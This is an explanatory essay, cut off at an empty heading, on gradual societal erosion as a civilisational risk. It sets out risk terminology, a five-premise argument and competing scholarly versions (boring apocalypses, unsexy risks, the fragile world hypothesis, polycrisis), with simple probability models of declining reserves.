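# Gradual societal erosion as a civilisational risk

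## What the argument says and the terms it uses

Gradual societal erosion is the loss, over years or decades, of capabilities that a society needs mainly under stress, such as spare equipment, trained staff, stockpiles and public trust. Most research on risks to civilisation concerns sudden disasters such as nuclear war, pandemics and asteroid impacts. Some writers, including Liu, Lauta and Maas (*Governing Boring Apocalypses*, 2024) and Kuhlemann (*Complexity, creeping normalcy and conceit*, 2019), consider this focus too narrow. They argue that civilisation could come into danger without any single great disaster, because its institutions and vital systems can weaken for decades while daily life looks normal.

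Two cities illustrate the difference. On 10 August 2026 an earthquake struck western Colombia, and Pereira was among the places it hit hardest. By early September the reported toll was 331 deaths and US$13.4 billion in damage, according to Martínez (2026) in *Colombia Earthquake Recovery Enters Fourth Week*. The earthquake destroyed more than 123,000 homes across the region. Three months after it struck, Pereira's human rights official said that rebuilding had not begun in the city, according to Alsema (2026) in *Three months after 7.5M earthquake struck Colombia, "reconstruction hasn't begun"*.

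Johannesburg's water crisis has no clear start date. In November 2026 the region's dams were full, yet some households in this city of about 6.2 million people had gone more than ten days without running water. Mike Muller, a former head of water affairs in the South African government, told King (2026), in *Johannesburg water crisis*, that the pipe network had been neglected for a few decades and that leaks now take more than 30 percent of the water supplied. *Why Do Joburg's Taps Keep Running Dry?* (Thorne, 2026) reports that the city recorded an average of almost 140 leaks a day between June 2025 and June 2026. Craig Sheridan, a water researcher in the city, told King that demand is also rising and that supply will be limited until the next dam opens in 2028 or 2029. But a South African Human Rights Commission inquiry, described in *SAHRC warns Gauteng water crisis is about failing infrastructure*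 (Bega, 2026), mainly blamed ageing infrastructure, leaks and failing institutions, and Sheridan says the backlog of repairs now far exceeds any budget the city could find.

### The basic terms

Disaster researchers divide risk into hazard, exposure and vulnerability. A hazard is an event or process that can directly cause harm, such as a night of hard frost. Exposure is the extent to which people and systems lie within the hazard's reach. A water pipe on an outside wall is more exposed to frost than one in the middle of the house. Vulnerability means the features that determine how much harm a given hazard does. If two pipes on the same outside wall are exposed to the same frost, the one without insulation is more likely to burst.

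These meanings are close to the official ones in *Understanding disaster risk*, a PreventionWeb guide from the United Nations Office for Disaster Risk Reduction, but usage varies. Liu and colleagues describe exposure as the interface between a hazard and a vulnerability. In *Systemic contributions to global catastrophic risk*, Arnscheidt, Beard and colleagues (2025) count part of exposure as vulnerability when they discuss the whole world, because the two are harder to separate at that scale. For example, a disease outbreak exposes one district at first, but air travel can then expose everyone.

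Liu and colleagues write the relation as a product:

risk = hazard × vulnerability × exposure

The three factors have no common units, so the multiplication signs are shorthand. They do mean that there is no risk if any factor is zero, as with an earthquake beneath a desert where no one lives.

Resilience is the capacity to absorb a disturbance and keep or regain the same basic functions. For example, when a pipe bursts, a household with some savings, a plumber's number and a friendly neighbour can have water again by that evening. Resilience can differ between systems in the same place. Williams (2026) reported in *Colombia's Power and Water After the Quake* that three days after the Colombian earthquake, electricity was back almost everywhere but the water supply had no restoration date. This may simply be because the pipes took more damage than the power lines.

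A reserve is a capability that a system does not need on an ordinary day but draws on under stress. A car's spare tyre is one. A less obvious example is public trust, which a government draws on when it asks people to leave their homes ahead of a flood. Redundancy is a narrower term. It means having more than one way to perform a function, so that the function continues if one is lost. If a town has two bridges and a flood carries one away, people can still cross the river. A steel beam in the council's depot is also a reserve, but it does not provide redundancy, because nobody can cross the river on it until engineers have built it into a bridge.

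Erosion here means a fall in reserves that continues for years or decades, whether or not ordinary output also falls. For example, a bus company that stops replacing its retired mechanics may run a full timetable for a long time while its reserve of repair skill shrinks.

A trigger is an event that starts a failure in an already weakened system. For example, an old car battery may fail to start the engine on a cold morning when a new one would have worked. The cold is the trigger and the battery's age is the weakness. Any event that plays this role is a trigger, whether it is as large as a war or as small as a clerical error.

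### What does not count as erosion

Deliberate reform can look like erosion from outside. A health ministry that closes a small hospital and moves its staff and beds to a larger one has ended an institution, but its capacity to treat people in an epidemic may be the same or better. The test is the capability available under stress, and the survival of a particular building or office is at most a clue to it. Motive doesn't determine whether a change is erosion either. Liu and colleagues sort vulnerabilities partly by how they arise: through omission, where nobody builds a defence; through negligence, where people act without enough care; and through intention, as when an intelligence service knowingly leaves a flaw in widely used software so that it can exploit the flaw later. Neglect is the typical source of erosion, but if a government openly sells off its emergency grain year after year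 and puts nothing in its place, reserves fall just as they would through neglect, although people may be more likely to notice.

Decline relative to rivals is also different from erosion. Britain's share of world output shrank through most of the twentieth century while its people grew richer and lived longer. A country can fall in a ranking because others have grown faster, even while its own reserves hold steady or rise, and a top-ranked country can be running its reserves down.

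Erosion is hardest to distinguish from a slow hazard. The United Nations vocabulary includes the slow-onset disaster, which emerges gradually, and ODM's *Disaster Risk Reduction Terminology*, a glossary on the website of Dominica's disaster office, lists drought, desertification and sea-level rise as associated causes. Climate change is a slow hazard because it harms people directly through heat, flood and drought. Erosion usually does damage by making other events more harmful. On a low coast, for example, the rising sea is the hazard and the failure to maintain the sea wall is erosion. Each can also worsen the other. PreventionWeb notes that climate change affects vulnerability and exposure as well. A government that spends its emergency fund on repeated floods has less left for the next one.

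### Collapse, global catastrophe and existential catastrophe

Collapse is a large and lasting loss of a society's ability to provide order and subsistence for most of its members. A country would have collapsed if, for years, most people could not rely on shops for food, or on police and courts for protection. A week of empty supermarket shelves after a storm would be too brief to count. Collapse in this sense can be fast or slow, but Arnscheidt and colleagues, writing about global collapse, mean a rapid change after which the global system could no longer provide for the material subsistence of most humans.

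A global catastrophe is a catastrophic loss of life and well-being on a global scale. The usual benchmark is the death of at least 10% of the people alive, which would now mean more than 800 million deaths. Arnscheidt and colleagues adopt this benchmark but don't treat it as a strict cut-off.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom defines an existential catastrophe as human extinction or the permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential. A loss from which humanity later recovers does not qualify. Potential here means what humanity could still achieve, so people who disagree about what is worth achieving may also disagree about which outcomes qualify. Arnscheidt and colleagues avoid the term because using it requires judging how bad other outcomes are compared with extinction.

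Collapse, global catastrophe and existential catastrophe do not always occur together. One country's collapse may ruin millions of lives but affect far less than a tenth of humanity, too few for a global catastrophe. A pandemic might kill a tenth of humanity while farms, courts and power stations kept working, which would be a global catastrophe without a collapse. If the whole world collapsed and rebuilt itself over five centuries, the loss of life would be immense, but the event need not be existential on Bostrom's definition. Permanent stagnation might be existential even without mass death.

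### The five premises

The argument for erosion as a civilisational risk has five premises.

1. Reserves in vital systems, such as those that provide water, food, power, health care and public order, can fall for decades.
2. Ordinary output hides the fall.
3. Past some threshold, a modest trigger produces a large failure.
4. The failure can spread worldwide.
5. Recovery may be very slow or never come.

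Premise 1 is about what can happen. To conclude that the world is in danger now, someone would also have to claim that reserves are falling and specify in which systems.

Premise 2 follows partly from the definition of a reserve. If a hospital needs forty nurses on a normal night and has fifty, it can lose ten without turning away a patient on such a night. Anyone could still discover the loss by counting the nurses, so the premise also requires that the people with the power to act, whether managers, ministers or voters, judge the hospital by the patients it treats.

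In premise 3, a threshold is a level of stress or reserve beyond which a small further change produces a large one. Once the hospital is down to its forty nurses, a bout of flu among them forces the rest into double shifts. Some of those then fall ill or resign, and the shortage grows without any further outside cause. A trigger counts as modest if the same system in good repair would have absorbed it. Rehiring a few nurses may not be enough to reopen the wards. Physicists and ecologists call this hysteresis, meaning that reversing the change that caused a failure does not by itself reverse the failure.

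Premise 4 extends the argument from one society to all of them. Arnscheidt and colleagues borrow an image of a hundred ladders leaning against a wall. If the ladders are tied together, each is much less likely to fall, but if they do fall, they all fall at once. Trade, finance and travel tie societies together in this way. Worldwide failure could also happen without these ties, if the same kind of erosion went on in many countries in parallel and one worldwide trigger hit them all while they were weak.

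Premise 5 is about what survivors could use to rebuild. A society that has given up its older, simpler methods cannot easily fall back on them when the complex ones stop working.

Premises 1 to 3 lead at most to the failure of a city's or a country's systems. If the failure spreads worldwide, the result could be a global collapse or a global catastrophe. It becomes an existential catastrophe only if civilisation never recovers.

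### A weak conclusion and a strong one

Writers draw two conclusions from this material. The weak conclusion is that erosion makes acute shocks deadlier, and the strong conclusion is that erosion alone is enough to cause catastrophe.

A little probability makes the gap plain. Let E be an existential catastrophe in the coming century, and let H be the occurrence of at least one great disaster in that time, such as a nuclear war or a severe pandemic. Then

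P(E) = P(H) × P(E | H) + P(no H) × P(E | no H)

where P(E | H) is the chance of existential catastrophe given that a great disaster happens. Suppose, with figures invented for illustration, that P(H) is 20%, and that erosion raises P(E | H) from 1% to 3%. The contribution of great disasters to the total then rises from 0.2% to 0.6%. That is the weak conclusion in its existential form. The strong conclusion concerns P(E | no H), the chance of existential catastrophe in a century with no great disaster in it. An estimate built only from a list of sudden hazards in effect sets that chance to zero; on the strong conclusion it is large enough to matter.

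The weak conclusion requires little more than premise 1. Reserves are by definition what a system uses under stress, so a shock that arrives after decades of erosion will, other things equal, do more harm. This doesn't require a threshold, because harm might rise in proportion to the reserves lost. Concealment helps to explain why nobody restores the reserves in time, but visible erosion would raise the death toll just as much. The harm also doesn't have to spread if the shock is already global, as the cooling after a very large volcanic eruption would be. Premise 5 is needed only for the claim that erosion turns a survivable disaster into a permanent loss.

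The existential form of the strong conclusion depends on all five premises. If the fall in reserves were visible, people would have decades to rebuild them. If there were no threshold, ordinary triggers would cause ordinary failures. If failure could not spread, the collapse would be limited to one society. If humanity recovered from a worldwide failure, that failure would be a global catastrophe but not an existential one. Someone who claims only that erosion could cause a global catastrophe can therefore drop premise 5.

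"Enough by itself" also needs care, because even the strong conclusion leaves room for a trigger. Liu and colleagues accept that a system full of weaknesses still needs something to set its failure in motion. What they change is the place of the word "existential" in their product. In the usual picture an existential hazard meets a vulnerable society:

existential risk = existential hazard × vulnerability × exposure

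In the alternative, the hazard is ordinary and the vulnerability is existential:

existential risk = hazard × existential vulnerability × exposure

The hazard here may be an event that nobody notices, or many small events. Dry summers, bank failures and strikes happen somewhere every year, so a society weak enough to collapse because of one would probably do so soon.

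## Four versions of the claim in the study of existential risk

Researchers on existential risk have made the erosion argument in four main ways, which do not all rely on the same premises. Liu and colleagues shift attention from hazards to vulnerabilities. Kuhlemann asks why slow dangers receive so little study. Manheim (2020) argues in *The Fragile World Hypothesis* that technological progress itself tends to make civilisation fragile. A fourth group uses complex systems theory to study how separate crises combine and spread.

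### Boring apocalypses

Liu and colleagues argue that a hazard great enough to destroy civilisation is sufficient but not necessary for an existential outcome, because an ordinary hazard could also cause one if it meets an existential vulnerability. They call these slower routes "boring apocalypses" and suggest they may be more likely than the spectacular ones, though they do not estimate the probability of either.

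Omission, negligence and intention, the three origins of vulnerability already mentioned, belong to a scheme of four kinds:

- An ontological vulnerability comes with human existence. People need food, water and air almost without interruption, so a long winter after a supervolcano's eruption could starve them.
- A passive vulnerability arises through omission. Their example in 2018 was asteroid defence, for which the technology existed but no programme did.
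- An active vulnerability arises through negligence. National electricity grids are centralised and much alike, so one solar storm could disable a great deal at once.
- An intentional vulnerability can serve a military purpose. The United States holds nuclear missiles ready to launch on warning of an attack, which strengthens deterrence but raises the chance that a false alarm starts a war.

They divide exposure along similar lines, and one of their cases is New Orleans. After Hurricane Katrina, the US government spent billions on rebuilding the city and encouraged residents to return, although it knew the city would stay unsafe even with better defences. People had reasons to go back that were unrelated to safety. A danger can therefore last for decades in full view, without the concealment in premise 2.

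Erosion covers only part of this scheme, because humans have always needed air and there has never been an asteroid defence that could decline. Premise 1 applies mainly to active vulnerabilities, such as the worldwide spread of uniform staple crops, which Liu and colleagues describe as a loss of resilience. They also assert premise 3, saying that a minor shock can tip a weakened system into collapse, and premise 4, saying that formerly separate civilisations have merged into one. On premise 2 they say little more than that weakened systems can look stable for some time. On premise 5 they say that collapse might lead to an existential outcome, but do not explain why survivors would fail to rebuild.

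The scheme excludes too little. Its examples range from the possibility that humanity lives in a computer simulation to greeting customs that spread disease. If the hazard may be an event that nobody notices, and the vulnerability may be almost any feature of a society, then nearly every collapse would fit after the fact. The taxonomy is therefore a good checklist for finding places to intervene, but poor evidence of how large the risk is. Liu and colleagues make a practical case for using it. They argue that a government that had removed the threat of pandemics and nuclear war might believe the danger was over, then lose everything to social strife or ecosystem collapse a few decades later. They also warn that repairs can create new vulnerabilities.

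### Unsexy risks

Kuhlemann, a lawyer and political theorist, argues that researchers prefer "sexy" risks to "unsexy" ones for poor reasons, among them cognitive biases and a failure of imagination. Nathaniel Cooke, who summarises her paper in an introduction to risk research for forecasters, gives three criteria for each type. A sexy risk belongs neatly to an academic discipline, as asteroid strikes belong to astronomy. It arrives suddenly, within hours or at most a few years, and it involves advanced technology as the cause, the cure or both. An unsexy risk cuts across disciplines, so no existing institution is responsible for it. It builds up gradually, often as damage to things people hold in common, and it comes mainly from human behaviour and attitudes.

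This version rests on premises 1 and 2. Kuhlemann explains concealment by "creeping normalcy", in which people lower their idea of what is normal as conditions worsen. This differs from the hospital example because the decline may be visible in daily life, but people forget that things were better. She relies less on the other premises, because gradual harm can become enormous without crossing a threshold, and a danger that is already worldwide does not have to spread. She also questions whether existential risks are much more pressing than other global catastrophes, so premise 5 matters less to her.

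Kuhlemann's main example, human overpopulation, has drawn the most resistance. She calls it the most unsexy and pervasive of all global catastrophic risks, but according to Cooke, the vast majority of scholars in the field do not take that view seriously. The dispute goes back to Thomas Malthus, who argued in 1798 that population tends to outgrow the food supply. According to the notes to an interview with Kuhlemann on the podcast Physical Attraction, new farming methods have since allowed the Earth to support many times more people, but how long that can last is an open question. The notes also include the rival diagnosis of overconsumption, in which the problem is how much people use rather than how many people there are.

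Someone can reject the example and still accept the typology. Climate change, which Cooke lists as another unsexy risk, has a large research field and a yearly United Nations conference, so a risk can meet the criteria and still attract plenty of attention. Neglect is also weak evidence of importance, because researchers may rightly ignore a danger that is small. In a 2018 talk, *Sexy vs Unsexy catastrophic risks*, Kuhlemann said that unsexy risks may be far more urgent than some or all sexy ones. To show that they are, she would have to compare particular risks, and the typology does not help with that.

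### The fragile world hypothesis

Manheim builds on Nick Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis, which compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. White balls are beneficial technologies, grey balls are mixed blessings, and a black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Bostrom worries that the urn contains a black ball, while Manheim worries that civilisation could collapse without one, because the white and grey balls pile up and the pile becomes unstable. He compares this to exploration that digs too deep and collapses the mine.

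The fragile world hypothesis is that if technological development continues indefinitely, systemic fragility will increase until a shock large enough to cause complete collapse is almost certain. Manheim thinks that restricting some technologies and governing the world more effectively could help with both fragility and the problem Bostrom describes. But preventive policing, one of Bostrom's remedies, would do nothing about fragility, because a fragile system can collapse without anyone intending harm. Manheim would fund technologies that increase resilience and make researchers in other fields think harder about how their inventions could fail.

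#### The arithmetic of dependence

The hypothesis starts from a simple model. Suppose a system needs every one of its components, and component *i* fails in a given year with probability F_i, independently of the rest. The system gets through the year only if every component does, so its chance of failure is

P(failure) = 1 − Π(1 − F_i)

where Π means that the terms for all the components are multiplied together. With 100 components that each fail with probability 0.1% a year, the result is 1 − 0.999^100, or 9.5%. That is a little less than the sum of the separate probabilities (10%) but about 95 times the failure rate of any one component. With 1,000 such components it would be 63%.

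Manheim illustrates the point with farming. In the past, a family farm needed a family, a blacksmith and draft animals. Losing any one of these could end the farm, but there were few of them, and a neighbour could often lend what was missing. A modern farm may need satellite positioning, specialised chips, an internet connection and software on distant servers. If the servers fail, a dairy farmer may not know what feed is in stock or how much to order. Manheim thinks this risk is probably not critical yet, but that dependence is growing.

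The formula alone does not show that complexity makes systems more fragile over time. If engineers use ten times as many components but make each one ten times more reliable, the system with 1,000 components still has a 9.5% chance of failing each year. Fragility rises only if dependence grows faster than reliability. This can happen even while reserves hold steady, so the process differs slightly from the fall in premise 1.

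#### Three ways to refute it

Manheim names three assumptions and says that the hypothesis fails if any one of them is false.

1. In at least one critical system, such as agriculture, communication or transport, new technology continues to increase efficiency at the expense of resilience. The assumption would be false if new technology came to favour robustness in all of them.
2. Economic growth does not produce such abundance that people can easily afford robustness everywhere. Eric Drexler, a technology researcher, has described a future of that kind. Fierce competition could use up the surplus, though, as in a scenario by the economist Robin Hanson in which simulated human minds compete for work.
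3. Fragility remains hard to find, so that some failures come as a surprise. If people could identify weak points cheaply, they could protect those points and would have less need for expensive general reserves.

To his credit, Manheim says what would prove him wrong, which is less clear in the other three versions. But his assumptions are not equally easy to check. To refute the one about efficiency, a critic would have to show that every critical system is becoming more robust, because a single fragile system is enough to sustain the assumption. Manheim considers the assumption about hidden fragility especially important. He mentions formal methods, by which engineers prove mathematically that software behaves as specified, as a trend that could work against it.

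#### Why firms underinvest in resilience

The expectation that efficiency will win over resilience rests on economics. The resilience of a whole system is a public good. People benefit from it whether or not they pay for it, so each has a reason to leave the cost to others. A firm weighs only its own losses, which are limited to the value of the firm.

Suppose a firm worth $50 million could buy a backup for $1 million a year that lowers its yearly chance of failure by one percentage point. The backup would save the firm an expected $0.5 million a year, which is less than it costs, so the firm declines. If the firm's failure would also cost other people $200 million, the backup would save the firm and those people a combined $2.5 million a year in expected losses. The firm's decision is sensible for the firm, but it leaves society an expected $1.5 million a year worse off.

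Arnscheidt and colleagues extend the argument to individuals and states, which also gain in the short term by choosing efficiency over resilience. They add that people who managed ecosystems for maximum output have often discovered, only after heavy losses, that they had removed what made those ecosystems resilient.

Governments do supply public goods, however, and can require firms to keep reserves, as they do with banks. The argument also explains low resilience better than declining resilience. If firms have always spent half of what they should, the system has always been too fragile, but it is not necessarily getting worse. Manheim attributes the decline to outsourcing. Each firm saves money by relying on specialists, sometimes on the same supplier as its competitors, and so adds dependencies that nobody has an incentive to back up.

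#### From fragile systems to collapse

Even in a world full of fragile systems, failures could be frequent, local and repairable. Manheim therefore sets three further conditions for collapse. People must be unable to replace the complex systems with simpler ones, for instance because the old equipment and skills have gone. Failures must be rare enough for builders to create systems far more complex than anyone can maintain or replace. And failures must coincide, either because one sets off another or because many systems depend on the same thing. With these conditions, Manheim's version asserts all five premises.

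The condition about rarity conflicts with the formula. A system that fails with probability 9.5% a year breaks down about once a decade, and its owners would notice and simplify or repair it. Manheim accepts that frequent, unrelated failures would probably stop complexity from building up. He answers that firms invest enough in safety to make failures less common but not enough to remove the underlying weakness. Suppose a company adds ten dependencies a year to its systems and reviews them only after a breakdown. If breakdowns come every five years, it never has more than about fifty unreviewed dependencies. If they come every fifty years, it may have five hundred, and the older versions it might have gone back to will be obsolete.

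This works only if people learn about weaknesses mainly through breakdowns. Cooke describes research on high-reliability organisations, such as air traffic control and nuclear power plants, where staff constantly search for small problems before they can cause an accident, so rare failures need not lead to complacency. But few software companies or food distributors operate this way, and Manheim notes that critical security flaws in software can remain undiscovered through many versions.

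#### The case of computer networks

Manheim grants that computer networks are a counterexample. They are highly complex but not fragile, because engineers designed them to survive the loss of parts. Simpler layouts, with the machines connected in a line or a ring, fail much more easily.

Such design can have a very large effect. Suppose each of the 100 necessary components in the earlier example had an identical backup that failed independently. The chance of both copies of a component failing in the same year would be 0.1% × 0.1%, or one in a million, and the yearly chance of the whole system failing would drop from 9.5% to about 0.01%.

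Manheim replies that engineers prepare for the faults they expect and keep only as many backups as the planned reliability requires. An unexpected fault may disable both the original and the backup. If one failure in ten strikes both copies, the system in the example has about a 1% chance of failing each year, a hundred times the chance with independent backups. One such fault was Spectre, a security flaw that affected every processor using a common technique for guessing which instructions would come next. Manheim argues that ecosystems are better protected because several different species can often do the same job, whereas two copies of a program contain the same bugs.

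The reply is sound for unexpected faults, but it leaves no simple link between complexity and fragility. Fragility then depends on whether engineers find faults faster than they introduce them. Manheim needs only one critical system to be fragile, so robust computer networks do not refute the hypothesis. But they show that people can build an enormous system and keep it resilient when they choose to pay for it. To call fragility inevitable, Manheim would have to show why the operators of food, power or transport systems could never do the same.

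*Fragile world hypothesis/polycrises*, a topic page on the EA Forum (a discussion site for the effective altruism movement), describes a weaker version. In this version, collapse is not inevitable but may deserve as much concern as extinction from people who give great weight to the far future. The reasons given are that rebuilding even once would be very difficult, that each further collapse could make the next recovery harder, and that a rebuilt society might have worse values. This version depends much less on the trend in fragility and much more on premise 5.

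### Synchronous failure and polycrisis

Manheim's components are mostly technologies and firms. In *Synchronous failure*, Homer-Dixon, Walker and colleagues (2015) study larger units, such as the world's financial, energy and food systems. They trace future crises to three long-term trends: human economic activity is growing relative to the natural systems it depends on, connections between societies are becoming denser and faster, and institutions, practices and technologies are becoming more alike. As firms pursue efficiency across huge markets, they also remove redundancy and slack.

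These trends feed three processes. In the "long fuse big bang", stress builds slowly until a system can no longer cope and changes abruptly. In "simultaneous stresses", several pressures combine, sometimes with a larger effect than the sum of their separate effects. In the "ramifying cascade", a sudden failure at one point in a tightly connected network spreads to others.

Overload occurs when stress exceeds coping capacity. A system with a capacity of 100 under 60 units of stress becomes overloaded if the stress rises above 100, or if the stress is unchanged and the capacity falls below 60. Only the fall in capacity is erosion. Much of what Homer-Dixon and colleagues describe is growing stress, including climate change and the increasing amount of energy needed to extract oil.

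The main case Homer-Dixon and colleagues use is 2008. The price of oil rose from $90 a barrel in January to nearly $150 in June and fell below $50 by the end of the year, while a crisis in American mortgages turned into a global financial crisis. They argue that the oil shock and the financial crisis helped to cause each other, though many people treat them as separate events. Years of easy credit had fuelled growth and the demand for oil, and cheap oil had made it practical to build houses far from American cities. When petrol passed $4 a gallon in June, many owners with long commutes could no longer afford these homes and defaulted, and securities that depended on their mortgages lost value. After the investment bank Lehman Brothers collapsed in September, banks could not tell which other banks were sound and stopped dealing with one another.

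The case tentatively supports premises 1, 3 and 4. Homer-Dixon and colleagues acknowledge that researchers have not agreed on what triggered the crisis, so the role of petrol prices is a proposal. The case does not support premise 5, because the financial system had run short of reserves but the states behind it had not. Central banks and governments stopped the crisis by using trillions of dollars and nationalising failing banks.

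Homer-Dixon and colleagues respond to the objection that their framework is too deterministic and pessimistic, because past crises often led to innovation and left societies better off. They answer that humanity is in a race between the growing severity of its problems and its improving ability to solve them, and that nobody can be sure of the result. They come closest to premise 5 when they say they think second chances are becoming rarer. A ruined society could once draw on resources and knowledge from places the crisis had not touched, but in a tightly connected world there may be few such places left.

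A harder problem is that the ratio of stress to capacity is meaningful only if researchers can measure the two independently, as Homer-Dixon and colleagues recognise. Otherwise the only evidence that stress exceeded capacity is that the system failed, so the explanation is circular.

#### The dispute over "polycrisis"

Lawrence, Homer-Dixon and colleagues (2024) develop the same line of thought in *Global polycrisis*. In their model, a crisis occurs when a fast trigger acts on a system that slow stresses have already weakened. Stresses such as inequality or ecological damage build up over years and decades and are fairly predictable. Triggers such as a bankruptcy or an uprising happen within days or months and are mostly unpredictable. Crises in different systems can become entangled in three ways: one stress weakens several systems, a crisis in one system sets off a crisis in another, or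 crises in several systems make each other worse. A global polycrisis occurs when crises in multiple global systems become entangled in a way that significantly degrades humanity's prospects.

The word became popular at the World Economic Forum's meeting in Davos in January 2023, and critics soon attacked it. Lawrence and colleagues report three complaints: that it hides the part played by capitalist interests, that overlapping crises are nothing new, and that the arguments behind it repeat Malthus by blaming population growth and scarce resources. They reject the comparison with Malthus as a misrepresentation. But they concede that the term has been vague, calling it a buzzword that until then had little content, and agree that it is of little use if it covers any coincidence of crises or all the world's ills.

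Their definition narrows the term but is hard to test. They deliberately leave the threshold of harm somewhat ambiguous, so two researchers could disagree about whether a given decade qualifies. They also say that the combined harm usually exceeds the sum of the harms the crises would have caused separately, but nobody can observe those separate harms. To estimate that sum for the pandemic and the war in Ukraine, for example, someone would have to model a world with only the pandemic and another with only the war. Lawrence and colleagues are certain that today's crises are interconnected but accept that exactly how is still unclear, so the interconnection is better described as a research programme than as a finding.

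The definition of a polycrisis has also become milder. According to the EA Forum page, an earlier version of the paper required an irreversible and catastrophic degradation of humanity's prospects. In the published version, a polycrisis can be anything from a sustained decline in quality of life to extinction. Premises 1, 3 and 4 remain, but premise 5 is now optional.

Much of this work draws on an older theory that has faced similar complaints. The sociologist Charles Perrow argued that major accidents are unavoidable in systems whose parts interact in complex ways and with little slack. He called these "normal accidents". Cooke notes that critics have found the theory vague, hard to measure and fatalistic. It has still greatly influenced safety practice.

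#### Amplification and latent risk

Arnscheidt and colleagues try to connect this work on entangled crises with research on the worst possible outcomes. They add two concepts to hazard and vulnerability. One is amplification, the process by which a hazard causes a catastrophe much larger than its direct impact. For example, the container ship *Ever Given* blocked the Suez Canal in March 2021 and cost billions of dollars in lost trade income. The trading system was already vulnerable, but amplification happened only once the ship ran aground.

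Latent risk is risk that lies dormant under present conditions and becomes active under others. One example is cooling the planet by spraying reflective particles into the upper atmosphere, which may reduce harm while the spraying continues. If a war or an economic collapse stopped it, temperatures would rise very quickly. Liu and colleagues list the same scheme as an active vulnerability, which suggests that latent risk is partly a new name for a familiar idea. The concept is useful because it draws attention to what happens after a catastrophe, when survivors might depend on things that present-day societies have used up or forgotten.

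Arnscheidt and colleagues see signs of rising global vulnerability in denser connections, declining diversity and growing reliance on advanced technology. They add that AI could contribute to catastrophe by gradually destabilising societies and economies, which other writers call accumulative AI risk. Their account includes premises 1 and 4, and premise 5 as an open possibility. Concealment plays only a small part. The account does not strictly need premise 3, because they think amplification can happen with or without a tipping point.

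Arnscheidt and colleagues have better evidence for the direction of each trend than for the total effect. The number of air passengers doubled between 2000 and 2019, for instance, which helps diseases spread. But they accept that connections also let resources reach places that run short, and that all three trends probably help the world absorb small shocks. They do not weigh fewer small disasters against a greater chance of a very large one, which they would need to do to show that vulnerability has risen overall. They also concede that a focus on "the global system" can hide the fact that some actors create far more risk than others.

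### Where the versions disagree

Researchers disagree about what sets off a failure. Liu and colleagues hold that even the weakest system needs some outside event. Cooke, describing research on global systemic risk, writes that sudden and sometimes catastrophic change can come from a system's internal behaviour alone. Lawrence and colleagues allow for a middle case, in which the trigger is the last small addition to a stress that has been building for years. The answer affects what a government should watch. It can look for likely triggers if outside events matter most, but if a system can fail on its own, the government can get warning only by monitoring the state of the system.

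The writers also disagree about how bad the outcome would be. Liu and colleagues and Manheim discuss existential catastrophe. Kuhlemann, Lawrence and colleagues, and Arnscheidt and colleagues can make most of their case with global catastrophes from which humanity recovers. Their claims are easier to defend because they don't need premise 5.

These researchers disagree most about whether fragility is inevitable. Manheim proposes that it is, if his assumptions hold and no strong force pushes the other way. Homer-Dixon and colleagues leave the question open. Lawrence and colleagues say that societies can manage the risks of a connected world but cannot eliminate them. Arnscheidt and colleagues think that some sources of vulnerability are very hard to avoid because networks tend to develop large hubs without anyone planning them. They think governments can still maintain backups and divide critical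 infrastructure into more independent parts. Liu and colleagues expect law and policy to reduce many vulnerabilities. Kuhlemann attributes neglect to bias, which people can in principle correct.

Some of this disagreement comes from the phrase "almost certain". If the chance of a global collapse stays at 0.1% a year, the chance of at least one collapse over 5,000 years is more than 99%, even though fragility has not increased. Given unlimited time, any constant risk leads to near-certainty. But if the yearly chance starts at 0.1% and falls steadily, halving every century, the total stays below 14% however long civilisation lasts. Anyone who denies that collapse is inevitable must therefore show that the risk will keep falling quickly enough, not just that fragility has stopped growing. Manheim expects ordinary technological progress to raise the risk, and most of the others believe that deliberate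 effort could lower it, but none of them has measured whether it is rising or falling.

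## Why a gradual loss of reserves can go unnoticed

Premise 2 is that a system's ordinary output can hide a fall in its reserves, even when millions of people use the system every day. A simple model of backup equipment shows how completely output can hide the fall, and how little effort it may take to detect it.

### Five pumps

Suppose a town has five water pumps, and any one of them can supply everybody. Each pump fails at a rate of 2% a year, whatever its age and whatever happens to the others, and nobody repairs a pump that has failed. The chance that a particular pump has failed by year *t* is 1 − e^(−0.02t), where e is about 2.718. The town runs dry only when all five have failed, so

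P(no water by year t) = (1 − e^(−0.02t))^5

| Year | Pumps working, on average | Chance that the water has stopped | Chance that only one pump is left, if the water still runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 3.4 | 0.4% | 4% |
| 50 | 1.8 | 10% | 33% |
| 80 | 1.0 | 32% | 61% |

On average the first pump fails after 10 years and the last after 114. Until the last one fails, every household has all the water it wants. A resident who looks only at the tap sees no difference between year 1 and year 80, although the chance of losing the supply in the coming year has risen from almost nothing to more than 1%.

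If an engineer visits once a decade and replaces whatever has failed, the chance that the town runs dry at some point in 80 years drops from 32% to about 0.16%. With yearly visits, it drops to about one in four million. Inspection without repair doesn't reduce the risk, but it lets the town know how large the risk is.

The same arithmetic shows why someone might cancel the visits. If all five pumps are good at the last visit, the chance that the water stops within the next ten years is only 0.02%. An official who cancels the visits saves money at once and will very probably have left the job before the water stops.

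Real pumps wear out, and pumps of the same age tend to wear out together, so the end could come more abruptly than in the model. More importantly, the model leaves out people, who could count five pumps in an afternoon. We still need to explain why they don't, or why they count the pumps and are not alarmed.

### Forgetting what was normal

In 1995 the fisheries biologist Daniel Pauly pointed out a flaw in how researchers judged fish stocks. Each generation of scientists took the stocks when their careers began as the baseline and measured losses from there. The next generation started with smaller stocks and took those as the baseline instead. Pauly called this "shifting baselines". If a stock shrinks by 1% a year, three scientists with successive 30-year careers each see it shrink by about a quarter, but over the full 90 years it shrinks by 60%.

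A fish stock is partly a reserve, because a large one can survive several bad breeding years. As the stock shrinks, a fleet can keep its catch steady for a while with better boats and nets, so the loss doesn't show in the catch, much as with the pumps.

In his 2005 book *Collapse*, the geographer Jared Diamond described a similar failure within a single lifetime, creeping normalcy, which Kuhlemann also discusses. Yearly fluctuations help to hide the slow trend. Suppose some measure of a city's condition starts at 100 and falls by one point a year, with random yearly fluctuations with a standard deviation of ten points. The city will seem to have improved on the year before in about 47% of years. Someone who compares years two decades apart will see an improvement only about 8% of the time, but few people remember conditions from twenty years ago well enough to make that comparison.

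Diamond's cases include Easter Island, which lost its forest over several centuries. Diamond suggested that the felling of the last palms shocked nobody, because palms had by then been scarce for longer than most islanders could remember. This is conjecture, since the islanders left no account of what they thought. Archaeologists also still dispute how much of the forest loss the islanders caused. Pauly's case is stronger because it concerns professionals whose job was to detect the decline and whose published estimates other people can check.

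Old records kept in constant units would correct both errors. But people can also draw the wrong conclusion from evidence they already have.

### Getting used to warning signs

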